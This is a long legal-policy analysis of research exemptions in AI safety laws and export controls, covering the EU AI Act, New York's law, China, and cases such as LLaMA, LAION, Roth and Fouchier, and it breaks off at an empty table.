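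Wernick and Meding favour reading "commercial" broadly, to include professional activity in general. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and it regulates public bodies such as police forces and welfare offices. They argue that if "commercial" excluded everyone who works without profit, the Act would miss many of the bodies it was meant to cover.

This argument does not fully support its conclusion, because a police force that builds its own face-recognition system puts it into service, and the definition of that term does not require commercial activity. The Act would therefore cover the police on either reading. A narrow reading would mainly exempt people who give AI away outside any business, which seems to be roughly the aim of Recital 109 for scientists.

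The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, states that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer makes no money from it. The AI Act has no equivalent sentence. Its Recital 103 provides only that putting AI components in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from them. A university could argue that "commercial" should mean the same thing in both laws. The Commission could answer that legislators included the rule only in the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble. The university's position is probably stronger for a small, occasional academic release, but no court has decided the question.

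### The guidance the Commission promised

The Commission could settle much of this without new legislation. In late 2025, when it proposed amendments to simplify the Act, it acknowledged requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). It promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* to make this "a priority". As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued any guidance devoted to the two exemptions.

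The promise specifically mentioned pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. Guidance written for those fields would probably explain when a hospital study becomes real-world testing, which would answer many of the questions Meszaros and colleagues raise. It might not cover uploaded models at all. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act's duties, and whether a licence or disclaimer that limits a model to research has any legal effect.

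### Stage-based rules in the Council of Europe and China

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Like the EU rules, it treats AI research differently before and after release, but its exemption has different limits. Article 3 excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

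The EU's real-world testing rule depends largely on where a test takes place, while coverage under the convention depends on how the test might affect people. The hospital recording system's status under the EU Act depends on whether the team is testing it for diagnosis. Under the convention, recording patients' conversations could interfere with their privacy whatever the team wanted to learn. By contrast, a crop-monitoring robot in an empty field would be outside the laboratory but unlikely to interfere with anyone's rights.

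The convention does not require commercial activity, so offering a model for free would not exempt an academic. It also has no separate exemption for finished systems used only for science. But it binds governments, not researchers, and each government decides how to implement it, so it would affect a university only through national law.

Article 2 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, applies them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. An earlier draft included research and development in its scope, but the final text removed this and added the exclusion.

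This rule does not depend on scientific purpose, so it exempts a company's internal tool as well as a professor's experiment. Its application to open weights is less clear. The Measures define a provider as someone who offers generative AI services, including through a programming interface, and do not mention publishing a model for download. A laboratory that only uploads its weights can argue that it provides no service and that the duties fall on whoever runs the model for the public. Under the EU Act, uploading the weights may be enough to trigger duties for the laboratory.

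Once a service opens to the public, the Chinese rule also applies to how it was developed. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property, so a university that launches a public chatbot is responsible for data it collected while it was exempt. Even before launch, separate Chinese rules from 2023 require ethics review of some AI projects.

### Applying the EU rules to the two cases

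In the joint-training case, the model is trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on the model and its purpose, so the company's plan to build a product from the model would disqualify the university too. In New York, by contrast, the university can be exempt while its partner is not.

Both partners are American, and the EU rules on general-purpose models would not apply to them while they trained the model in New York and kept it out of the Union. If the university then published the weights, people in the Union could download them, and the university would probably have placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market. An open-source licence would not remove any duties. The university could argue that its release was not commercial, but this would be difficult if its corporate partner expected to profit from the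 model.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the project. Under New York's law, the partners could avoid the transparency report by letting the university release the model. In the EU, that choice might affect which partner had the duties, but one of them would still have to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the Union.

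The biology model's 2 × 10^24 operations are 20 times the threshold for general-purpose models, but the guidelines' rule of thumb doesn't cover it because it produces DNA or protein sequences rather than language, images or video. A narrow purpose can also put a model out of scope, whatever its size. DAC Beachcroft cites an example from the guidelines of a model trained with 10^24 operations to fill in damaged or missing parts of images, which is likely to be out of scope.

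The laboratory could therefore probably publish the weights without any duties under the general-purpose rules, and it would not need a research exemption. The Commission could counter that Annex XIII of the Act, which lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This implies that legislators thought a biological model might qualify. But the Commission would first have to show that the model was general-purpose, perhaps by pointing to the many tasks it could perform across all forms of life. A model that did only one thing, such as designing toxins, would stay outside these rules.

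## How company work can pass as academic research

A company could take advantage of a research exemption by having a university do some of its work, or by presenting its own work as science. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The paper cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That would hardly matter to a company that spends $112 million on a training run. Such a company would more likely want to avoid having to publish a safety framework, report incidents or delay a release.

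### Joint projects and shared staff

Companies and universities worked together on AI long before there were AI safety laws. In 2017 IBM promised $240 million over ten years for a joint laboratory with MIT. Yann LeCun kept his professorship at New York University after Facebook hired him to run its AI laboratory in 2013, and Geoffrey Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade.

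A company does not become exempt from New York's law by employing a university professor. The joint-training case is harder to judge if the company formally takes no part in the training. The company could donate all the computing, worth about $225 million at the rental price assumed earlier, and arrange visiting appointments at the university for its engineers. The university would run the project, own the model and claim the exemption, while a separate agreement would give the company early access to the results.

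Company work can pass as academic research only if a regulator considers who ran the training but not who paid for it, who employed the engineers and who saw the results first. Officials could learn all of this by requesting contracts and payroll records, but they might have no reason to request them, because an exempt university files nothing with the state.

A similar division of labour produced Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Academics at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich developed the underlying method with the company Runway, and a start-up called Stability AI supplied the computing power for training. Two months after the release, Stability AI raised about $100 million. The academic work became the basis of a business without anyone having to disguise it, and since no AI safety law applied to the project, nobody was avoiding one.

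Companies can gain a more formal claim on academic results by sponsoring laboratories. In 1998 the drug company Novartis agreed to pay a plant biology department at the University of California, Berkeley, $25 million over five years. In return it got the first chance to negotiate licences for about a third of the department's discoveries. By most measures the work was still academic, since professors proposed the projects and published their findings.

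A law that withdrew its exemption whenever a company was involved would affect a lot of ordinary science. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require academics to find a company partner, even for research with no foreseeable application. Bizzaro and Napolitano worry more about these honest collaborations than about abuse of the exemptions. They argue that the EU exemptions already depend on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research.

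### Licences and spin-outs

The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 allowed American universities to own and license inventions they make with federal money, and Congress wanted them to do so. A licence to a company is therefore poor evidence that a project was commercial from the start.

Academic AI often becomes commercial when researchers start companies, as well as through licences. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the deep-learning boom. They then founded a company with no products, which Google bought the next year for a reported $44 million. David Baker, whose laboratory at the University of Washington built ProteinMPNN, co-founded the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, which launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion.

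A spin-out that takes only people and know-how becomes a frontier developer if it then trains a new model with more than 10^26 operations. If it takes finished weights instead, the state laws mostly impose no duties on it for that model. Buying a New York university's model gives a company no duties, because legislators dropped the clause that would have transferred them to the buyer. A buyer in California would have none either, but a private Californian university would have had duties before the sale.

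EU law comes closer to closing this route, because its duties begin when someone supplies a model to the market. A university that sells a general-purpose model to a company for use in the Union has probably supplied it to the market. Yew and colleagues note that a company can also be the provider of a model it had another organisation develop, if it markets the model under its own name. At least one of the two would therefore be responsible, though they might argue about which.

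Meszaros and colleagues write that even honest developers often cannot judge the commercial potential of early research, so a real academic project and a disguised one may look identical until someone signs a licence. A regulator would need earlier evidence, such as an agreement from before training began giving a company the right to buy the model.

No university is known to have trained a frontier model, so this route is untested for models of that size. Licensing smaller models, such as the one in the biology-model case, is routine and creates no duties under the state acts.

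### Whether a university's research can be commercial

American courts have already had to decide, in a patent case, whether research is non-commercial just because a university does it. John Madey, a physicist, directed a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of the equipment. He fell out with the university and left, then sued when Duke kept using the equipment. Duke relied on an old judge-made exception for people who use a patented invention only to experiment.

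A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the exception covers only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, according to a summary by the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD, *Madey v. Duke University, 307 F.3d 1351 (Fed. Cir. 2002)*, 2020). It does not cover work that furthers the user's legitimate business, even if the user makes no profit. The court reasoned that research furthers a university's business by educating students, raising its status and attracting grants.

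Cai writes in the paper *Madey v. Duke University* that the Federal Circuit had never before considered whether to treat a nonprofit research institution differently from a company, and that its ruling practically eliminated the experimental use defence for academics. When the case returned to the trial court, Duke conceded that the research had served its business of educating students, according to the blog post *burying the experimental use doctrine* (2004).

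A judge could not simply apply this reasoning to New York's RAISE Act. If all research that educates students counted as business, no university project would qualify for the exemption, and legislators plainly meant some to qualify. Judges had also created the patent exception themselves and could narrow it, while New York's exemption is statutory. But treating everything a university does as academic would let a company obtain an exemption by paying a university to take part. The words "to the extent" in New York's clause give judges a reason to consider the purpose of each project.

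### Models released only for research

A research licence limits what people may do with a model, but it does not stop them from copying it. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Meta gave the weights to approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and company laboratories. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had some copies taken down, but the weights kept spreading.

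On 13 March a group at Stanford introduced Alpaca, which it had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. The team also prohibited commercial use because LLaMA's licence did, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and Alpaca was not safe enough for general use. The team took its public demonstration offline about a week later, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. By then it had published the training data and code, so others could repeat the work.

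The licences restrained some companies. The software company Databricks used Alpaca's data for a demonstration model called Dolly that March, then had its own employees write 15,000 new examples so that it could release a second version for commercial use. The people who shared LLaMA on 4chan ignored its licence. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model. The following month Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it.

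No AI safety law covered these models at the time, so Meta was not escaping one. The current American laws would not apply either, because the largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly half of one per cent of the states' threshold. The model would exceed the EU threshold for general-purpose models more than five times over, so Meta might now want to argue that giving weights to approved researchers served only scientific purposes.

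That argument would be stronger before the leak than after it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, whom Pistillo quotes, argue that a public release probably ends the scientific exemption, because research is unlikely to be the release's only purpose. But Meta did not release the weights publicly; they were leaked. A legal test based only on the developer's intent would not account for how sending weights to large numbers of applicants makes a leak very likely.

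A company can also gain from research use without selling anything, as Meta did with LLaMA. Outsiders quickly made the model run on ordinary laptops and found cheap ways to fine-tune it, which helped Meta's designs become a standard. Yew and colleagues cite similar arguments that outside developers of open-source AI in effect work for free on technology that companies can easily add to their products. Academics benefited too, since few could have trained a comparable model.

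### LAION and the copyright exemption

LAION, a nonprofit association in Hamburg, publishes lists of links to online images, with descriptions of the images. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, has more than five billion entries. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's data, and PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that major technology companies have also used the data to train image generators. Yew and colleagues describe "data laundering" as the deliberate commercial use of datasets intended only for research. LAION's datasets are open to everyone, but companies still benefit from copying that a nonprofit did under the rules for research.

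Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION after he found his pictures in one of its datasets. German law, following a 2019 EU directive, lets research organisations copy works so that computers can analyse them. Heise online's *AI Training* explains that copyright owners cannot opt out of this exception, although they can opt out of a similar one for commercial users. It therefore mattered a great deal whether LAION counted as a research organisation.

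Besides barring preferential access for a company with decisive influence, the directive requires a research organisation's primary goal to be scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The organisation must also operate on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by an EU country.

The directive's preamble describes decisive influence as control through a structural position, such as being a shareholder or member. It also expressly allows research organisations to partner with companies and use their technology.

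Kneschke pointed to LAION's ties to companies, but the Hamburg Regional Court found in 2024 that he had not provided enough evidence, according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). The court saw no commercial purpose, because LAION gave its dataset away. *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* explains that a company's influence would have disqualified LAION only if the company had also received preferential access. The court added that AI companies' activities did not count as LAION's just because some of its members had paid jobs there. On that reasoning, a university would not lose its status just because some of its researchers also work for a company.

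Kneschke lost again in December 2025. According to the press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hamburg appeal court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) classified creating the dataset as applied research because the work was methodical, verifiable and intended to produce knowledge later. Companies could use the dataset too, but that made no difference because no company had decisive influence over LAION. The court also held that the general exception protected LAION because the picture agency's opt-out was not machine-readable. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

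The definition requires both control and preferential access before an organisation loses its status, which produces some surprising results:

| Organisation | Does a company control it? | Does that or another company get results first? | Is it a research organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, on the evidence in court | No | No | Yes |
| A large university with one sponsored laboratory | No | Yes | Yes |
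| A nonprofit institute that publishes everything at once | Yes | No | Probably |
| A nonprofit institute that shows its owner results first | Yes | Yes | No |

The university in the table is the most important case for AI. Novartis had a claim on a third of one department's discoveries, but it did not control the University of California. A frontier developer that sponsored a single laboratory would not control the university either. To use this definition in a safety law, legislators would have to apply it to the laboratory or the project.

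OpenAI has tried to use the same copyright exception. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued it because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that OpenAI invoked the exceptions for both research and general use. In November 2025 the court held that OpenAI was not a research organisation, noting that it had not claimed to reinvest all its profits in research or to have a recognised public mission. This was a first-instance ruling and concerned only copyright law.

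The copyright test also does not assess safety, so LAION could be a genuine research organisation and still distribute something harmful. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that its LAION-5B dataset included links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following August, but companies had already trained models on the original.

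### Internal models as scientific research

In the EU, a company may not need a university to claim a research exemption, because the exemption in Article 2(6) for AI made solely for scientific research also applies to companies. AI companies commonly use new models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months. A company could argue that such a model is a scientific tool because it helps staff do research.

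Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models. The organisation's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the case against that claim. The first step is to show that the Act applies to internal use. A company puts a system into service when its own staff in the Union begin to use it, so the Act would apply from then on. The Act might also apply if the system ran abroad and only its output reached staff in the Union.

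General-purpose models are a harder case, because the duties that apply to them begin when they are placed on the market. Pistillo argues that a model is not very useful to a company until engineers connect it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. He adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable general ones.

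The last step is to read Article 2(6) narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the developer must have built and used the model only for science. A general model that also writes product code or answers questions for the legal department would fail this test. So would a model meant to improve the company's next product if, as Pistillo argues, product-oriented research falls outside the exemption.

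Two of Pistillo's examples show the difference. Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, to learn how its brain and body produce behaviour. That project looks like science even though a company took part. Google DeepMind also built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, and used it to improve data centres, chip design and the training of Gemini itself. The company would struggle to describe that work as research with no other purpose.

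Pistillo's argument depends heavily on Recital 97, although he objects to using Recital 109 to widen the research exemption. He could answer that Recital 97 clarifies what placing on the market means, while Recital 109 contradicts an article. But Recital 97 also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and this use does not affect people's rights. A developer would say its research assistant fits this description. The Commission could reply that research on the next model is essential to an AI company's business, but the text does not settle the point.

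On balance, Pistillo's reading of Article 2(6) is better, because the word "sole" would otherwise have very little effect. But a company decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. To challenge its decision, the Commission would have to know that the model existed and what the staff were using it for.

### Regulatory arbitrage in the EU

Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, warned about regulatory arbitrage, or choosing the legal category with the lightest rules, while the Act was still a proposal. In the abstract of her paper, which appears in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she criticises the proposal for not accounting for how modern research combines disciplines and mixes public and private bodies. Yew and colleagues cite her point that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, and her view that it would be unfair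 for an organisation to claim the exemption and keep its results secret.

That view conflicts with how the Act seems to work. If uploading a model ends the exemption, as Wernick and Meding argue, a secretive laboratory can keep its exemption while an open one loses it. A laboratory could publish its findings but keep the weights private, which would satisfy Colonna without triggering the Act's duties. Other scientists would find it harder to check the results, but the public would face less risk from a hazardous model.

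Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could use an exempt research arm to hire the best scientists and collect patents, then give up the exemption once it had driven out competitors. This would mainly harm competition, because the company would still have to comply with the Act when it released a product. They also describe a company that moves work into research knowing that some of the data or models will probably leak into its products. This is a more serious safety problem, because the company might never check the material and regulators might never learn where it came from.

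Meszaros and colleagues list four hypothetical ways to test medical AI under realistic conditions while claiming to be in the laboratory. One is the silent recorder in a hospital room. The developer could also:

- hire a company in India to test the system on patients there;
- feed small amounts of live data into what it calls a simulation;
- split a diagnostic platform into several systems, get approval to test one in a hospital, and let the others benefit from the results while they officially stay in the laboratory.

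They stress that anyone who used these methods would probably break the law, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the Union wherever the developer is. This argument is weakest for the tests in India. If the system's output affected only Indian patients, the Act might not apply until the developer brought the system to Europe, and those patients would have had none of its protections. The other methods involve real patients in Europe, so an inspector who could see where the data came from and where it went would have a good case. But it would be hard to get an inspector to look at a project if the developer had told the authorities nothing about it.

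### The lack of known cases

Defenders of research exemptions can reply that no frontier developer is known to have escaped an AI safety law in any of these ways. Yew and colleagues concede that little avoidance of the EU Act has been documented so far, and they rely partly on examples from other fields.

The lack of known cases is not reassuring, because none of the rules on large models has been enforceable for even a year, and a company that passed off its work as academic would leave little public evidence.

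Defenders of the exemption have a better argument, which is that the biggest companies would gain little from using it. A large frontier developer already needs a safety framework for its other models, and covering one more adds little work. To use a university's exemption, the developer would have to give the university some control over a very valuable model, and it would risk a scandal if the arrangement became public. A newer company that had never trained a frontier model would gain more, because it could put off writing its first framework.

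Whaling shows what can happen to a research exemption when the incentive is stronger. The international whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year in the name of research, and whose whalers sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify because its design, including the number of whales, was not reasonable for its stated scientific aims. The judges reached this decision without trying to work out what Japanese officials really wanted.

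A court could ask similar questions about a training run, such as whether the experiment needed such a large model and whether anyone had planned how to analyse the results. But this can take a long time. In the whaling case, the Antarctic programme had been running for nine years when the court ruled, and Japan started a redesigned one the following year.

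## Export controls: research that will be published

American export controls exempt research that scientists are free to publish, regardless of who employs them or what they hope to achieve. A company can use this exemption only by letting its competitors see the results, so it gains little by passing off commercial work as academic. The drawback is that the exemption can also cover dangerous results, which publication makes no safer.

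Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, such as advanced chips, under the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department controls weapons under the Arms Export Control Act.

### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American scientists. Physics Today describes how the government used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several scientific societies protested. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, concluded that Soviet officials had obtained a lot of American technology,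 but little of it through universities or open publication.

President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency must classify the research, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money.

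The directive covers only federally funded research, and it allows restrictions set by statute. Agencies can also review a project for classification after it has begun, which Physics Today calls a loophole. The directive's drafters thought that growing partnerships between government, universities and industry might cause "a more significant problem" than academic publishing had.

### The fundamental research test

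BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* puts the policy into law in section 734.8, which also covers research without federal funding. Technology or software from fundamental research is not subject to the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics and of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

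The exemption therefore depends largely on the contract with the sponsor. Berkeley Lab, a federal laboratory that the University of California manages, warns its staff that they can also lose the exemption by accepting limits on team members' citizenship.

| Condition that the researchers accept | Are the results still exempt? |
|---|---|
| A short delay so that the sponsor can file a patent | Yes |
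| A check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets | Yes |
| A sponsor's right to veto publication | No, unless the veto expires or the sponsor gives it up |
| A ban on foreign team members | Generally not |
| A government agency's right to refuse publication | Only after the agency's conditions are met and the researchers are free to publish |
| A general reminder to obey export laws | Yes |

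These rules are much more precise than New York's undefined "academic research", and they don't depend on who paid for the work.

The test still depends on what the researchers intend. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. If a team later decides to keep its results secret, the results become subject to the regulations at that point. By then the team may already have shared them with colleagues in other countries, and an official would find it hard to prove that the team had never meant to publish.

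The exemption covers only what the research produces. If a chip company gives a university controlled design information for an experiment, that information remains controlled even if the university publishes all its findings. Equipment is not exempt either.

### Foreign colleagues and deemed exports

BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. A scientist can make one by talking to a colleague, or by letting the colleague inspect equipment in a way that reveals how it works. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents, and the scientist needs a licence only if sending the same information to the colleague's country would require one.

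More than half of American doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas. Without the exemption for fundamental research, a professor working on a controlled subject might need licences to hold an ordinary laboratory meeting.

### Professor Roth's drone research

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research with his students, among other offences. The Sixth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011), sets out the facts. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that Roth partly owned, to develop plasma actuators for military drones. The actuators use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a wing. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. For its second phase he signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied,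 and the contract barred foreign nationals from the work.

Roth nevertheless proposed Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese, as graduate assistants. After the company objected, everyone agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. Roth saw no need to keep the data from Dai, who eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. When Dai was close to finishing his doctorate, Roth tried to replace him with Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student who had already had access to a testing device built for the project.

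This brought in the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but that its subject was already in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on a lecture trip to China. In May 2006 he took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with other reports, and a laptop containing a related weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

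In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles or services without a licence. He argued on appeal that the data was not yet military, because the company planned to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first. The Sixth Circuit rejected this, holding that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the official list of weapons technology.

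The Justice Department said that the drones were meant to be weapons or surveillance systems. Roth received a four-year sentence. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case (Export Law Blog, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal*, 2011), and he was in prison from 2012 to February 2015. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes his conviction as the first for a deemed export.

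The State Department's rules have their own exemption for fundamental research, which, like New York's AI exemption, covers only accredited institutions of higher education. The Sixth Circuit did not consider whether it applied to Roth. He would have struggled to use it even though his university was accredited, because the contract restricted who could see the results and part of the work took place at a company.

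Roth was convicted after ignoring several clear warnings. A professor who honestly misjudged whether a project was fundamental research would be much harder to convict. But as the ruling shows, American arms controls cover a weapon from the first stage of its design, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes most development before release.

### Ron Fouchier's influenza paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. He planned to publish the work in *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government decided he needed an export licence to send the manuscript out of the European Union, because EU rules cover technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens. Officials saw the licence as the only instrument available to them, according to a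 presentation from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021).

Fouchier called this censorship and applied for the licence under protest. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June. Erasmus then sued to establish that it had never needed a licence.

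The EU's rules exempt "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a specific practical goal. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled that Fouchier's work did not qualify. Health Meaning's *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017) reports that the judges saw a practical purpose in making the virus airborne. They accepted that others had already described the methods, but found that the team's own choices had led to new results. They also thought that preventing the spread of weapons mattered more than avoiding a delay in publication.

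*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, adds that the court wanted any exception read strictly. The court also held that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. This would be a significant change if a court applied it to AI, because New York and the EU both let developers judge first whether they are exempt.

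In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling. The court held that there was no longer a dispute to settle, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one, and that the lower court should not have taken the case. The appeal judges therefore did not decide whether the research was basic, whether publishing it had required a licence, or how much weight officials should give to a scientist's own view.

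The district court's reading of the wording was reasonable, but its test is hard to apply. Fouchier's team wanted to know which mutations let the virus spread between mammals, which is a question about how nature works. The answer could also help officials watch for dangerous strains, and the team had to make an airborne virus to find it. If making the virus counts as a practical goal, most experiments have one. Charatsis concludes in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the exemption's meaning is disputed in both Europe and the United States.

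An American team would have been in a stronger position under the Export Administration Regulations. Section 734.7 treats a manuscript as published once its authors submit it to a domestic or foreign journal, intending it to be made public if accepted. The US government instead tried to influence the paper through its biosecurity advisers.

### The EU and Australia

The EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021 but kept the exemption for basic scientific research and a separate one for information in the public domain. Neither exemption covers research merely because a scientist intends to publish it. A European team can therefore need a licence to publish a result with a practical use, even though nobody would need one to share it once it is published. The European Commission's guidance for researchers suggests considering how close a technology is to use, which is easier to assess than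 a scientist's main motive but still leaves many intermediate cases unclear.

Australia moved closer to the American model in 2024, when its parliament amended the Defence Trade Controls Act. The amendments made it an offence to supply controlled technology to certain foreign people inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. Universities worried that this would harm their collaborations, and legislators added an exception for fundamental research. It covers basic and applied research whose results the researchers intend to disclose or would ordinarily publish, unless someone has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons. Restrictions for commercial secrecy do not end the exception, so Australia is more generous than the United States to academics with a corporate sponsor.

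### The rule on AI model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first American export controls on AI model weights. They applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure that the states later adopted. The controls covered only "closed" weights (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), so a developer that had published its weights needed no licence. BIS also intended to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

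The rule extended to weights produced abroad with controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions, so it could have applied to a European university. If the university kept such a model private, it might have needed permission from the US government to send it to a partner in another country. It could have avoided this requirement by posting the weights on a public website.

Information counts as "published" only if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Meta's first LLaMA model was available only to approved researchers, so it would not have met this definition before it leaked. A model above the rule's threshold released under the same restriction would have remained controlled.

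BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The agency formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and removed the category for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The list now has no category specific to AI model weights, published or not.

### Remote access to chips

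The same November rule tightened controls on the remote use of American chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that letting someone use a computer remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. Suppliers and data centres outside the United States now need a licence if they know the chips will provide significant computing power to organisations based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

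Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At half of peak speed, that many chips would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about two months to train the model in the biology-model case.

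It is not completely clear whether Chinese universities count. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to "companies" headquartered in these countries, while the background section uses the broader word "entity". A university is an entity in the ordinary sense, so a cautious data centre operator would treat Tsinghua like a Chinese company.

On that reading, the rule could also affect European universities. If ETH Zurich let Tsinghua use a tenth of its Alps supercomputer for a joint project, it would exceed the threshold and probably need a licence, even though the chips were already in Switzerland. A Chinese student enrolled at ETH should not make a licence necessary, because the rule depends on where an organisation is headquartered.

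The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The National University of Singapore cannot use that exception, so its suppliers would normally need a licence. American universities that train models on machines in the United States are largely unaffected, since their chips are not exported.

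A promise to publish doesn't help with any of this, because the exemption for fundamental research covers technology and software, and the new rule controls hardware. Universities had a broad exemption when American export policy on AI focused on model weights, but they have none now that it focuses on chips.

### Why publication has opposite effects

Publishing a model's weights can free it from export controls and bring it under AI safety law. The table shows this for a research model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

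| | The developer keeps the weights | The developer sends them to one research partner abroad | The developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
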